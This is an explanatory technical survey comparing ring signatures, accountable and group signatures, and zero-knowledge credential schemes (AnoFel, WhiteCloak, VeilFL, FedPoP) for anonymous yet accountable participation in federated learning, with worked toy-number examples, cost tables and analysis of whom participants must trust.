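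One way to do this is to give each member a straight line for each round, starting at her identity number and rising with a secret slope. Each signature reveals one point on the line, and the digest of the update determines which point. One point doesn't reveal her identity number, because a line from any starting number could pass through it. Two different points determine the line, and therefore the number where it starts.

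Suppose the member's identity number is 5 and her slope is 3, with arithmetic wrapping around at 11. Her first update reveals the point at position 2, where the line's value is 5 + 3 × 2 = 11, which wraps to 0. Her second reveals the point at position 7, where the value is 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which wraps to 4. Anyone can calculate the slope from these two points, since (4 − 0)/(7 − 2) is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting two steps of 3 from the first value, 0, gives −6, which wraps to 5, her identity number. Each signature also has to prove that its point is on the right line.

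Other schemes allow more than one signature before they reveal a name. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed one for blockchain payments in *Linkable, k-Times Traceable, and Revocable Ring Signature for Fine-Grained Accountability*. It links a member's signatures while there are fewer than k of them, and the k-th makes it possible to identify the member. The size of a signature does not depend on the size of the ring.

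Public tracing needs no authority, but *PLATRS* objects that it exposes the signer to everyone who sees the repeat. If a patient's phone crashed during a sensitive study and submitted twice, the tracing would reveal her diagnosis. Tracing repeats also doesn't identify a member who sends one poisoned update in every round.

### Signatures that an authority can open

To find out who sent a single bad update, someone needs a key that can open the signature. Xu and Yung proposed accountable ring signatures for this purpose, according to *An Anonymous yet Accountable Contract Wallet System using Account Abstraction* (2023). The signer chooses an opener as well as a ring. In a typical scheme, she encrypts her public key for the opener and proves, without revealing the key, that it matches the private key she signed with. The opener can decrypt it and publish the result with a proof that it is correct,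 which prevents a dishonest opener from accusing someone who didn't sign.

Suppose the opener's private key is 6, which gives the public key 2⁶ → 18. To encrypt her public key, 9, member 2 picks the random number 3 and attaches two numbers to her signature: 2³ = 8 and 9 × 18³ → 2. The opener computes 8⁶ → 13 and divides 2 by 13 modulo 23, which gives 9, member 2's public key.

*AIFL* (Chen, Gao and Deng, 2024) applies this idea to federated learning on small connected devices. Its signature builds on the scheme in *Short Accountable Ring Signatures Based on DDH* (Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues, 2015), whose signatures grow only with the logarithm of the ring's size. Cryptocxf's code repository, also called *AIFL*, describes two changes to such schemes. Several aggregators, the servers that combine the updates, share the power to open signatures, and each can check that its share of the key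 is genuine.

Another straight line can split the opener's private key, 6, among three aggregators. The line starts at 6 and has a secret slope of 2, so the aggregators at positions 1, 2 and 3 receive the shares 8, 10 and 1. Any two can open a signature together. To open member 2's signature, aggregator 1 computes 8⁸ → 4 and aggregator 2 computes 8¹⁰ → 3. They then extend the line back to its start by squaring the first result and dividing by the second, so 4²/3 gives 13, the number the single opener needed. The aggregators never have to reveal their shares or put the whole key together.

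Opening takes very little computing time. In VeilFL, which splits its opening keys in a similar way, Mishra and colleagues measured 1.85 milliseconds for the first stage when two of three people had to cooperate and 3.97 milliseconds for five of nine. In *PLATRS*, which has a single opener, opening took 0.48 milliseconds with a ring of 1,024, while signing took 9.9 milliseconds and checking took 3.9. Its signatures were about 110 kilobytes. Because opening is so fast, dishonest openers could quickly identify everyone. At the speed of the five-of-nine committee, opening 300 updates would take just over a second.

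### How AIFL finds and penalises dishonest participants

Aggregators with an opening key still need a way to decide which signatures to open. AIFL looks for malicious updates using cosine similarity, which compares the updates' directions, and entropy weighting, which usually gives more influence to measurements that vary more between participants. The aggregators can then open the signature on a suspicious update and penalise the sender.

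AIFL also pays participants. It sets the prices with a Stackelberg game, a model in which one side announces its terms and the others then choose their best response. The prices take account of each participant's "anonymity budget". Paying different prices could narrow the anonymity set. If the server can see what each update earned, and only two participants accepted the highest price, an update paid at that price came from one of those two.

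Chen and colleagues report that AIFL was more accurate than Krum, even when half the participants were attackers. On image data divided unevenly between participants, its advantage was 0.32% on handwritten digits, 29.1% on CIFAR-10, 79.17% on CIFAR-100 and 11.86% on Tiny-ImageNet. Krum is a weak baseline in these tests because its guarantee doesn't hold when half the updates are bad, and because it keeps only one participant's update. If that participant has images from only a few of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, the model will do badly even without an attack. So the comparison doesn't show how much AIFL's detection would improve on a stronger filter.

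### Group signatures and the administrator

Kanchan, Jang and colleagues (2022) propose GSFL, a group signature, in *Efficient and Privacy Preserving Group Signature for Federated Learning*. A trusted administrator manages the group, checks each participant's identity, issues the signing keys and can name the sender of any update. The administrator also watches for suspicious behaviour and removes offenders.

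GSFL differs from an accountable ring signature mainly in who decides the rules. In a ring, participants make their own keys, and the signer chooses the other members and the opener. A server that wanted to catch cheats would need to limit that choice by accepting only signatures with a certain ring and opener. The two schemes would then work in much the same way, except that the GSFL administrator also helps to create the keys.

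To save time, a GSFL participant makes one signature and reuses it for a session of many rounds. Kanchan and colleagues estimate from the typical time for each operation that signing takes 29.7 milliseconds and checking takes 40.7. Including encryption and averaging, they estimate a total of 80.6 milliseconds for the first round and 46.6 for each later one.

Reusing the signature makes it less useful for both of its purposes. A signature made in the first round can't cover updates that don't exist yet, so it can't show whether someone has changed a later one. Kanchan and colleagues argue that the server can't tell participants apart because they all have the same signature, but in their algorithm each signature includes a value based on the participant's own key and fresh random numbers. If participants' signatures differ, the server can link all of a participant's updates in a session. If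 they are identical, they work like a shared password, and the administrator can't use them to find out who sent an update.

### Linking faults before naming anyone

VeilFL tries to limit the power of openers by splitting it between two committees. One holds the key for checking whether the same member committed several faults, and the other holds the key for identifying that member. No one sits on both committees.

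Each VeilFL participant has a secret number u, which produces the tag for the round, like the private key in a linkable ring signature. Every submission also contains an encrypted copy of g^u. When a public log confirms a fault, the first committee decrypts this copy. All of a member's faults lead to the same g^u, so the log can count them. If the count reaches a limit q, the second committee can convert g^u into an entry in the directory of registered members.

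If u is 5, the first committee recovers 2⁵ → 9. In an ordinary ring, 9 would be a listed public key and identify the member at once. VeilFL instead keeps a private directory containing a different number, which the member calculated at registration from the second committee's public key. If that committee's private key is 4, its public key is 2⁴ = 16 and the member's entry is 16⁵ → 6. To find the entry, the second committee raises 9 to the power of 4, which also gives 6. The issuer, who keeps the directory, then looks up the name.

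Naming a member this way leaves their accepted updates anonymous, because anyone who knows g^u still needs u to calculate the member's tags.

Only a repeat submission or an update that exceeds a size limit counts as a fault. Two servers check the size together without either seeing the update. Mishra and colleagues prove that nobody can falsely attribute a fault to an honest participant who submits at most once per round, as long as the two servers follow the protocol and do not collude. An update that exceeds the limit by accident still counts as a fault, which is one reason to require several faults before naming anyone.

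### The dispute over opening

The main argument for opening a signature is that it deters cheating. A hospital that poisons a shared model anonymously risks only having its update rejected, but one that can be named risks its membership and reputation. The organisers can also cancel its key so that it can't return in the next round. Kanchan and colleagues go further and say that nobody can trust information from anonymous senders who can't be traced.

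The main argument against opening is that a key that can identify a cheater can identify any other participant too. In AIFL, the aggregators that receive the updates also share the opening key, so if enough of them collude, they can name the sender of every update. Splitting the key among independent holders reduces this risk. If each holder has a 10% chance of being dishonest, the chance of participants being exposed is 10% with a single opener, 2.8% when two of three must cooperate, and about 0.09% when five of nine must. The lower figures assume independence, which is unlikely if all nine work for the same company.

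Rules about when a signature may be opened depend on the key holders to follow them. In PLATRS, the blockchain records every official opening, but the authority could also decrypt a signature in private and leave no trace. In VeilFL, the cryptography does not prevent a dishonest majority of a five-of-nine committee from using its key before anyone has committed a fault. The risk lasts as long as someone keeps the signatures, because anyone who later steals enough key shares can open them. PAPR, a scheme described by Mishra and colleagues, makes secret openings harder by hiding who is on the committee, so the authority has to contact the members through a public request.

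The table below shows how the designs divide these powers. It covers only what the signatures reveal; an update's content or network route may still identify its sender.

| Design | Who can link a member's updates | Who can name the sender | Whom participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ring signature, as in Yang and colleagues and Orabi and colleagues | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Linkable ring signature | Anyone, within one round | Nobody | Nobody |
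| Traceable ring signature | Anyone, within one round | Anyone, after a repeat | Nobody |
| *PLATRS* | Anyone, within one event, unless the signer has modified the software | One authority | The authority |
| AIFL, by Chen and colleagues | Enough aggregators acting together | Enough aggregators acting together | The aggregators, up to the threshold |
| GSFL, by Kanchan and colleagues | The administrator, and possibly the server within a session | The administrator | The administrator |
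| VeilFL, by Mishra and colleagues | Anyone, within one round; the first committee, after a fault | The second committee and the issuer, after q faults | Both committees, the issuer and the two servers |

Even honest openers can expose an innocent participant if the detector makes a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of honest updates, at random, and the openers name the sender each time. Over 50 rounds, 39% of honest participants would lose their anonymity at least once. If the system first linked each participant's flags and named only participants with three or more, this would fall to 1.4%.

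But filters are more likely to wrongly flag participants whose data is unusual. A detector that compares updates could repeatedly flag the car that drives mostly on snow, until the car reached any limit on flags. VeilFL avoids this problem by counting only breaches of fixed rules, but this means it can't act against a harmful update that stays within the size limit. AIFL can look for such updates, but it is more likely to name honest participants with unusual data. Barring a member without learning their name would make a false alarm less harmful, though the member would still be excluded from training.

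## Proving membership and good standing in zero knowledge

A server could bar a cheater without learning their name if every participant had to prove, before each upload, that they are registered and that none of the banned uploads was theirs. A ring signature proves only that they are registered, but a general zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, can prove both.

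A ring signature is in effect a zero-knowledge proof of one fixed statement, that the signer knows the private key to one of a given set of public keys. General proof systems can prove any statement that a computer can check with arithmetic. The designer writes the conditions as a circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications, and marks each input as public or private. The participant proves that she knows private inputs that satisfy every condition. More conditions make the circuit longer, but with Groth16, a widely used system from 2016, a proof stays at about 130 bytes.

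### Proving membership of a long list

A circuit that compared a participant's entry with every entry on the list would grow with the list as fast as a ring signature does. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one number, the root, remains.

Suppose four participants have the entries 8, 9, 13 and 4, and the hash of a pair (a, b) is the remainder when 2a + 3b is divided by 23. The pair (8, 9) gives 20 and the pair (13, 4) gives 15. Hashing 20 and 15 gives the root, 16. Participant 2 proves that she knows an entry that leads to 16. Her private inputs are her own entry, 9, its neighbour, 8, and the 15 from the other half of the tree, and the server sees only the root.

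Doubling the list adds one hash to the circuit, so a list of 512 needs nine hashes and a list of a million needs 20. The entries are public, so the participant also has to prove that she knows the secret that corresponds to her entry.

### Registering and uploading in AnoFel

In AnoFel, by Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi, each entry on the list is a commitment to a dataset. A participant first takes her data to a certifier, such as the hospital that produced the records or the company that made her fitness tracker. The certifier signs a digest of the data together with her long-term public key. She then computes

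commitment = H(H(data), public key, salt)

where the salt is a random number that prevents others from testing guesses about the contents. She posts the commitment on a public bulletin board. With it she posts a proof that she knows the contents and her private key, and that an approved certifier signed the data. The proof hides which certifier signed, because the name of a memory clinic could reveal her diagnosis.

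In each round, she does the following:

1. She downloads the current model from the board. Everyone gets the same copy, so the server can't single her out with a special one.
2. She trains the model and encrypts her update with the public key of a committee of aggregators.
3. She creates a new signing key pair and computes a one-time tag, H(long-term private key, H(new public key)).
4. She proves that she knows the contents of one of the commitments on the board and that the tag is correct.
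5. She signs the package with the new key and posts it.

Her anonymity set is everyone whose commitment was on the board when she made the proof. People can join at any time, so she specifies which version of the list each proof uses.

The aggregators add up the encrypted updates, add encrypted noise for differential privacy, and jointly decrypt the total. The tests used three aggregators. If any two can decrypt, two dishonest aggregators could read individual updates.

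The one-time tag ties the new key to a registered participant, so an outsider can't replace the update and sign the replacement. Unlike the tag in a linkable ring signature, the one-time tag changes with every new key. A participant who posts five updates in one round therefore produces five tags that nobody can link to one person. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi assume that participants follow the protocol during training, so their proofs don't cover repeated uploads. A second tag, computed from the long-term private key and the round number, would reveal them.

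### What AnoFel costs

Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi tested three image models. The table gives participants' times for a group of 16, aggregators' times for 512 and accuracy for 256:

| | LeNet5 | ResNet20 | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 61,700 | 273,000 | 832,000 |
| Participant's time per round | 1.7 s | 3.1 s | 7.8 s |
| Part of that spent training | 0.59 s | 1.26 s | 4.01 s |
| Update before encryption | 121 KB | 527 KB | 1.6 MB |
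| Encrypted upload | 9.2 MB | 41 MB | 124 MB |
| Aggregator's time per round | 38.5 s | 151.4 s | 504.3 s |
| Accuracy without noise | 99.21% | 88.86% | 44.05% |
| Accuracy with noise | 98.99% | 85.18% | 32.90% |

In the group of 16, the membership proof took up 48% of a participant's time with the smallest model, 25% with the middle one and 10% with the largest. Generating the proof took 0.80 seconds with 16 participants and 1.25 seconds with 512, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds in both cases. The separate proof needed for registration took about two seconds. These times come from a workstation processor running 64 threads, so a phone would be much slower.

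Encryption is the larger burden on the network because it makes each update about 77 times as big. With 512 participants and the largest model, uploads would total 63 gigabytes per round, and every aggregator would have to fetch them all. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi suggest keeping the encrypted updates in separate storage and posting only their digests on the board. That storage would also have to accept anonymous uploads.

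The tests simulated the board on the same machine. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi estimate from published blockchain measurements that 256 validators would take up to 15 seconds to confirm a post and eight would take about 2 seconds. They put a full round with the largest model at around 70 seconds, but that figure uses the aggregation time for 16 participants. With 512 participants, aggregation alone takes more than eight minutes.

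AnoFel can also hide which study a participant belongs to. She sends her encrypted update to her own study's committee and encrypted zeros to other studies' committees. With four committees and the largest model, she would upload nearly 500 megabytes per round. She also has to use the same four committees every round, because two sets with only one committee in common would reveal her study.

### Certified data without a check on training

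The certificate prevents participants from registering invented data if the certifiers are honest. But the proof attached to an update shows only that the sender registered a dataset, not that she trained on it. A registered participant could encrypt 10.0 instead of 0.40, and the aggregators couldn't detect the change.

Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi describe two possible extensions. Certifiers could include the type of data in the certificate, so that nobody could use a medical dataset to join a traffic study. Participants could also prove that they trained the posted model correctly on the committed data. That would prevent made-up updates, but the circuit would have to cover the whole training calculation. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi leave an efficient version to future work.

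### Banning a cheater whose credential keeps changing

AnoFel has no way to exclude a participant after a bad upload, since the next one comes with a new key and tag. Lu, Cui and Lu, in *WhiteCloak* (2026), solve this problem with a blacklist. Each participant has a secret number i. In every round, she picks a random number ξ and computes a new credential:

credential = PRF_i(ξ)

PRF stands for pseudorandom function, whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know i. She sends the server both the credential and ξ.

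The small group from the earlier examples shows how a ban works, with ξ^i modulo 23 in place of a real PRF. Member 2's secret number is 5. In round one she picks ξ = 3 and gets the credential 13. The server catches her breaking a rule and puts the pair (13, 3) on the blacklist. In round two she picks ξ = 4 and gets 12, which the server can't connect to 13. To take part, she now has to prove that her secret number doesn't turn 3 into 13. It does, so she can't prove this. Member 3's secret number is 7, which turns 3 into 2, so he can prove that the entry isn't his without revealing the 2.

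Every participant makes three proofs:

- The issuer, which runs registration, has signed a commitment to her secret number.
- Her credential for this round comes from that number.
- The number doesn't produce any credential on the blacklist.

All three proofs must concern the same hidden number. Otherwise a banned member could combine her own credential with a blacklist proof from a friend who isn't on it. WhiteCloak links them with HICIAP, a method for showing that several Groth16 proofs share a hidden input. Participants can reuse their proofs for older parts of the blacklist and make new ones only for recent additions.

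Because participants choose ξ themselves, the credential doesn't stop someone from entering the same round twice. If everyone had to use the hash of the round number as ξ, anyone who entered twice would produce the same credential both times, as in a linkable ring signature.

### Allowing for mistakes

WhiteCloak bans a participant only after q offences. It keeps q blacklists and moves an offender up one list with each offence, and only the top list excludes anyone. To find out whether she has offended before, the server asks her to prove that she isn't on the lower lists. If she can't, it moves her up.

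In one test with 100 participants and q = 2, the server caught five offenders in one round and five in a later one. It banned only the one participant who was in both groups. Waiting for more than one offence protects most honest participants from random errors, as in the earlier example of naming participants only after several flags.

Lu and colleagues also let bans expire after a set time. A participant can appeal without giving her name. She resends her original proof with the digest she submitted at the time, and the server rechecks the proof.

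### Removing a bad update from a masked sum

In secure aggregation, the server can't just leave out a bad update, because the masks cancel only when everyone's number is in the sum. Suppose the server rejects clinic A in the three-clinic example. Clinics B and C sent 3,470 and 3,070, which add up to 6,540, but their true total is 600. The difference comes from the masks they share with A: B subtracted 3,110 and C subtracted 950. Adding these back gives 10,600, which wraps to 600. Dividing by the remaining 900 records gives an average of 0.67.

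The server recovers the missing masks with help from the other participants. At the start, each participant splits the secret behind its masks into shares, as the AIFL aggregators do with their opening key, and gives the shares to other participants. If enough of them return their shares, the server can recalculate the masks. Secure aggregation already uses this method when phones drop out. The recovered masks could expose clinic A's rejected update, so such protocols usually give each update an additional private mask.

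Some protocols, such as Flamingo, reuse the secrets behind the masks for many rounds. When someone cheats, the server knows their current credential but not the older one they used to set up their masks. Lu and colleagues have each participant create an extra credential, then prove that it isn't on the blacklist and that it belongs to the same person as one of the old credentials. If nobody can do this for an old credential, the server removes its masks. Honest participants never have to link their upload to their old credential.

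A cheating clinic could also send an acceptable update with the wrong mask. If clinic A added 8,110 instead of the agreed 3,110, the average would be 5.64 instead of 0.64. WhiteCloak extends ACORN, a 2023 secure aggregation protocol that can detect this problem but can't identify who caused it. In WhiteCloak, both clinics commit to the mask they share. If their commitments differ, both reveal the mask, and the other participants reconstruct the correct one from their shares to see who lied.

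### What a size limit can prevent

WhiteCloak needs a rule that the server can enforce without reading updates. It uses the one from ACORN, in which each participant proves in zero knowledge that her masked update is within a size limit.

Suppose clinic A may move the parameter by at most 0.25 from its current value of 0.50. It can no longer send 10.0, but it can still send 0.25 instead of its honest 0.40, which lowers the average from 0.64 to 0.625. The limit must also cover the number of records A claims. If A could claim 9,100 records instead of 100, sending 0.25 would lower the average to 0.29.

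The proof must also account for arithmetic that wraps around. PINE, the size check in VeilFL, limits the sum of the squares of an update's values. If the arithmetic wraps at 101 and the limit is 10, the values 10 and 2 would wrongly pass, because 100 + 4 = 104 wraps to 3. PINE includes a separate check to prevent this.

A size limit makes each bad update less harmful, but it doesn't prove that the sender trained honestly. In the hospital experiments by Tertulino and colleagues, limiting update size gave no protection against fake hospitals that trained on reversed outcomes. WhiteCloak would never blacklist such a hospital if its updates stayed within the limit.

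### What WhiteCloak costs

Lu and colleagues compared WhiteCloak with ACORN for 500 participants and a blacklist of 25. With a model of 19,000 parameters, a round took 8.01 seconds in WhiteCloak and 6.59 in ACORN. With a language model of 818,000 parameters trained on Shakespeare, a round took 521.69 seconds in WhiteCloak and 519.92 in ACORN. Of the extra 1.77 seconds, the blacklist proofs took 0.76 and removing bad updates took 1.01.

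In the Shakespeare test, each participant exchanged an extra 35.68 kilobytes, 34.9 for the blacklist and 0.78 for removals. Elsewhere the paper gives the extra traffic as 0.03 kilobytes per participant and the total for the smaller model as 5.70 kilobytes, but both figures appear to be megabytes mislabeled as kilobytes. The detailed results list 5.71 megabytes for the smaller model. For Shakespeare, they list 29.15 megabytes, which is 0.03 more than ACORN's 29.12 and roughly matches the extra 35.68 kilobytes.

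The added work grows with the blacklist but hardly depends on the size of the model. The time to make a blacklist proof grows in proportion to the number of new entries, and combining the proofs takes longer as more batches of entries build up. A service that bans thousands of people over several years would therefore require more work from every honest participant than this test shows.

### Whom WhiteCloak's participants must trust

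Lu and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, although it may try to identify people from what it sees. A dishonest server could report valid uploads as faulty and ban honest participants. For this case, Lu and colleagues sketch a shared record of every check, which participants could audit.

The issuer must give each person only one secret number, since a banned member with a second number could return at once. Network addresses need separate protection, such as Tor or a mix network.

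An issuer working with the server could also link uploads to participants. Participants present i when they register, so the issuer could keep these numbers, compute PRF_i(ξ) for each participant and see which result matches an upload. The server could do the same alone if the numbers were short or predictable. To prevent both attacks, each participant could choose a long random number and have the issuer sign it without seeing it, as in VeilFL.

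### Credentials that need no list

VeilFL, by Mishra and colleagues, uses an anonymous credential called a BBS signature. The participant hides her secrets in a number M, and the issuer signs it by computing

A = M^(1/(x + e))

where x is the issuer's private key and e is a random number that belongs to the credential. In the small group, let M = 9, x = 4 and e = 2. Dividing by 6 is the same as multiplying by 2 modulo 11, so A is 9², which leaves a remainder of 12. Raising 12 to the power of 6 gives 9 again, which confirms the signature. Real BBS signatures use a different kind of group, in which anyone can do this check with the issuer's public key.

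If the participant showed the number 12 every time, the server could link her uploads. For each upload, she therefore raises the numbers in her credential to new random powers and proves that she derived the result from a valid credential.

The proof's size doesn't depend on how many people have registered. Making a submission took 2.11 milliseconds and checking it took 3.01, or 1.86 per submission when checked in batches of 1,000. These times don't include the network or PINE's work on the update. The part that both servers receive is 608 bytes.

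A design can use zero-knowledge techniques and still leave uploads linkable. *Chu-ko-nu*, a secure aggregation protocol from 2024, describes its login as anonymous and based on zero-knowledge proofs. But each upload includes a pseudonym and a public key that the participant registered in advance, so the server can link all uploads made with them. The authority that issued the pseudonym can also decrypt it to recover the participant's real identity.

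### Proving participation after training

A participant may later want to prove that she helped train a model, for example to claim a share of the income or to ask a company to remove her contribution. *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) lets her do this without revealing who she is. It avoids general zero-knowledge proofs because of the computation they require.

After training, the participants jointly sign the model with a threshold signature, which requires a minimum number of signers, such as 90 out of 100, and doesn't show who signed. The server sends this signature and a secret key K to everyone who took part. The company that will use the model gets the signature's verification key and a check value calculated from that key and K.

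To prove participation, a person first sends the company a digest of the model, which the company compares with its own copy. She then has to show that she knows K. Suppose the verification key hashes to 3 and K is 5. The check value is then based on 3⁵, which equals 13 in the usual small group.

1. The company picks the random number 4 and sends her 3⁴, which leaves 12.
2. She raises 12 to the power of K, which leaves 18, and returns it with the signature.
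3. The company undoes its random number. Dividing an exponent by 4 is the same as multiplying it by 3 modulo 11, so it computes 18³, which leaves 13.

The result matches, and the company hasn't learned K. Everyone from the same training round has the same K and signature, so the company can't tell who is making the claim. It also can't link her claims about different models.

İşler and colleagues measured 0.0612 seconds for a proof. They report 0.97 seconds of extra time per training round with 100 participants, but their detailed results list that figure as the time for secure aggregation itself. Making and combining the signatures took about 0.40 seconds. Creating the signing keys took less than 0.1 seconds for ten participants, and 49 seconds for 100 participants when 90 of them had to sign.

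Any participant could give the shared secret K and the signature to a friend, who could then make the same claim. The digest also has to match exactly, so the proof fails if the company has changed even one parameter. The method proves only that someone took part, not that their update was honest or useful.

İşler and colleagues rejected ring signatures for this purpose because the list of keys would show who might have taken part, and because any member could sign without the others. A ring of everyone eligible would reveal less about who took part, but one member could still sign alone.

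### Choosing between these proofs and ring signatures

The designs solve different problems, and the tests ran on different machines, so the times below are only a rough guide:

| Design | What it needs in advance | Time to make and check a proof | Effect of a larger group | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring signature, as in Monero | A list of public keys | 0.20 s and 0.20 s with 1,024 members | Time grows in proportion | Membership |
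| AnoFel, by Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi | Certifiers, a bulletin board, aggregators and a trusted setup | 1.25 s and 0.005 s with 512 members | Proving time grows slowly; checking time stays the same | Membership and a certified dataset |
| WhiteCloak, by Lu and colleagues | An issuer and a trusted setup | 0.76 s in total for the blacklist step with 25 entries | Depends on the blacklist instead | Membership, fewer than q offences and an update within the size limit |
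| VeilFL, by Mishra and colleagues | An issuer, two servers and two committees | 0.002 s and 0.003 s, without the size check | None | Membership, one upload per round and an update within the size limit |
| FedPoP, by İşler and colleagues | Jointly created signing keys | 0.06 s in total | Key creation takes much longer | Past participation |

In AnoFel, each doubling of the membership list added about 0.09 seconds to the time needed to make a proof. At that rate, a participant on a list of a million would need about 2.2 seconds, and the server would still check the proof in 5 milliseconds. The Monero ring signature would take more than three minutes to make and more than three minutes to check. For 300 uploads and about 1,000 members, the server would need 1.5 seconds to check AnoFel's proofs and about a minute to check ring signatures. For a few dozen hospitals, a ring signature is fast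 enough and much simpler.

Ring signatures also require less trust during setup. Groth16 requires someone to generate public data from secret random numbers and then destroy those numbers. Anyone who kept the numbers could forge proofs and pose as a member, but couldn't use them to identify honest participants. Lu and colleagues mention newer systems that avoid this setup or make it more flexible, but produce larger proofs.

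An issuer's credentials are also harder to audit than a public list. Members of a ring can count the keys and ask the organiser to account for them, and AnoFel's participants can count the commitments on the board. In WhiteCloak and VeilFL, only the issuer knows how many credentials exist. A dishonest issuer could create a thousand extra credentials for fake participants, whose proofs would all be valid.
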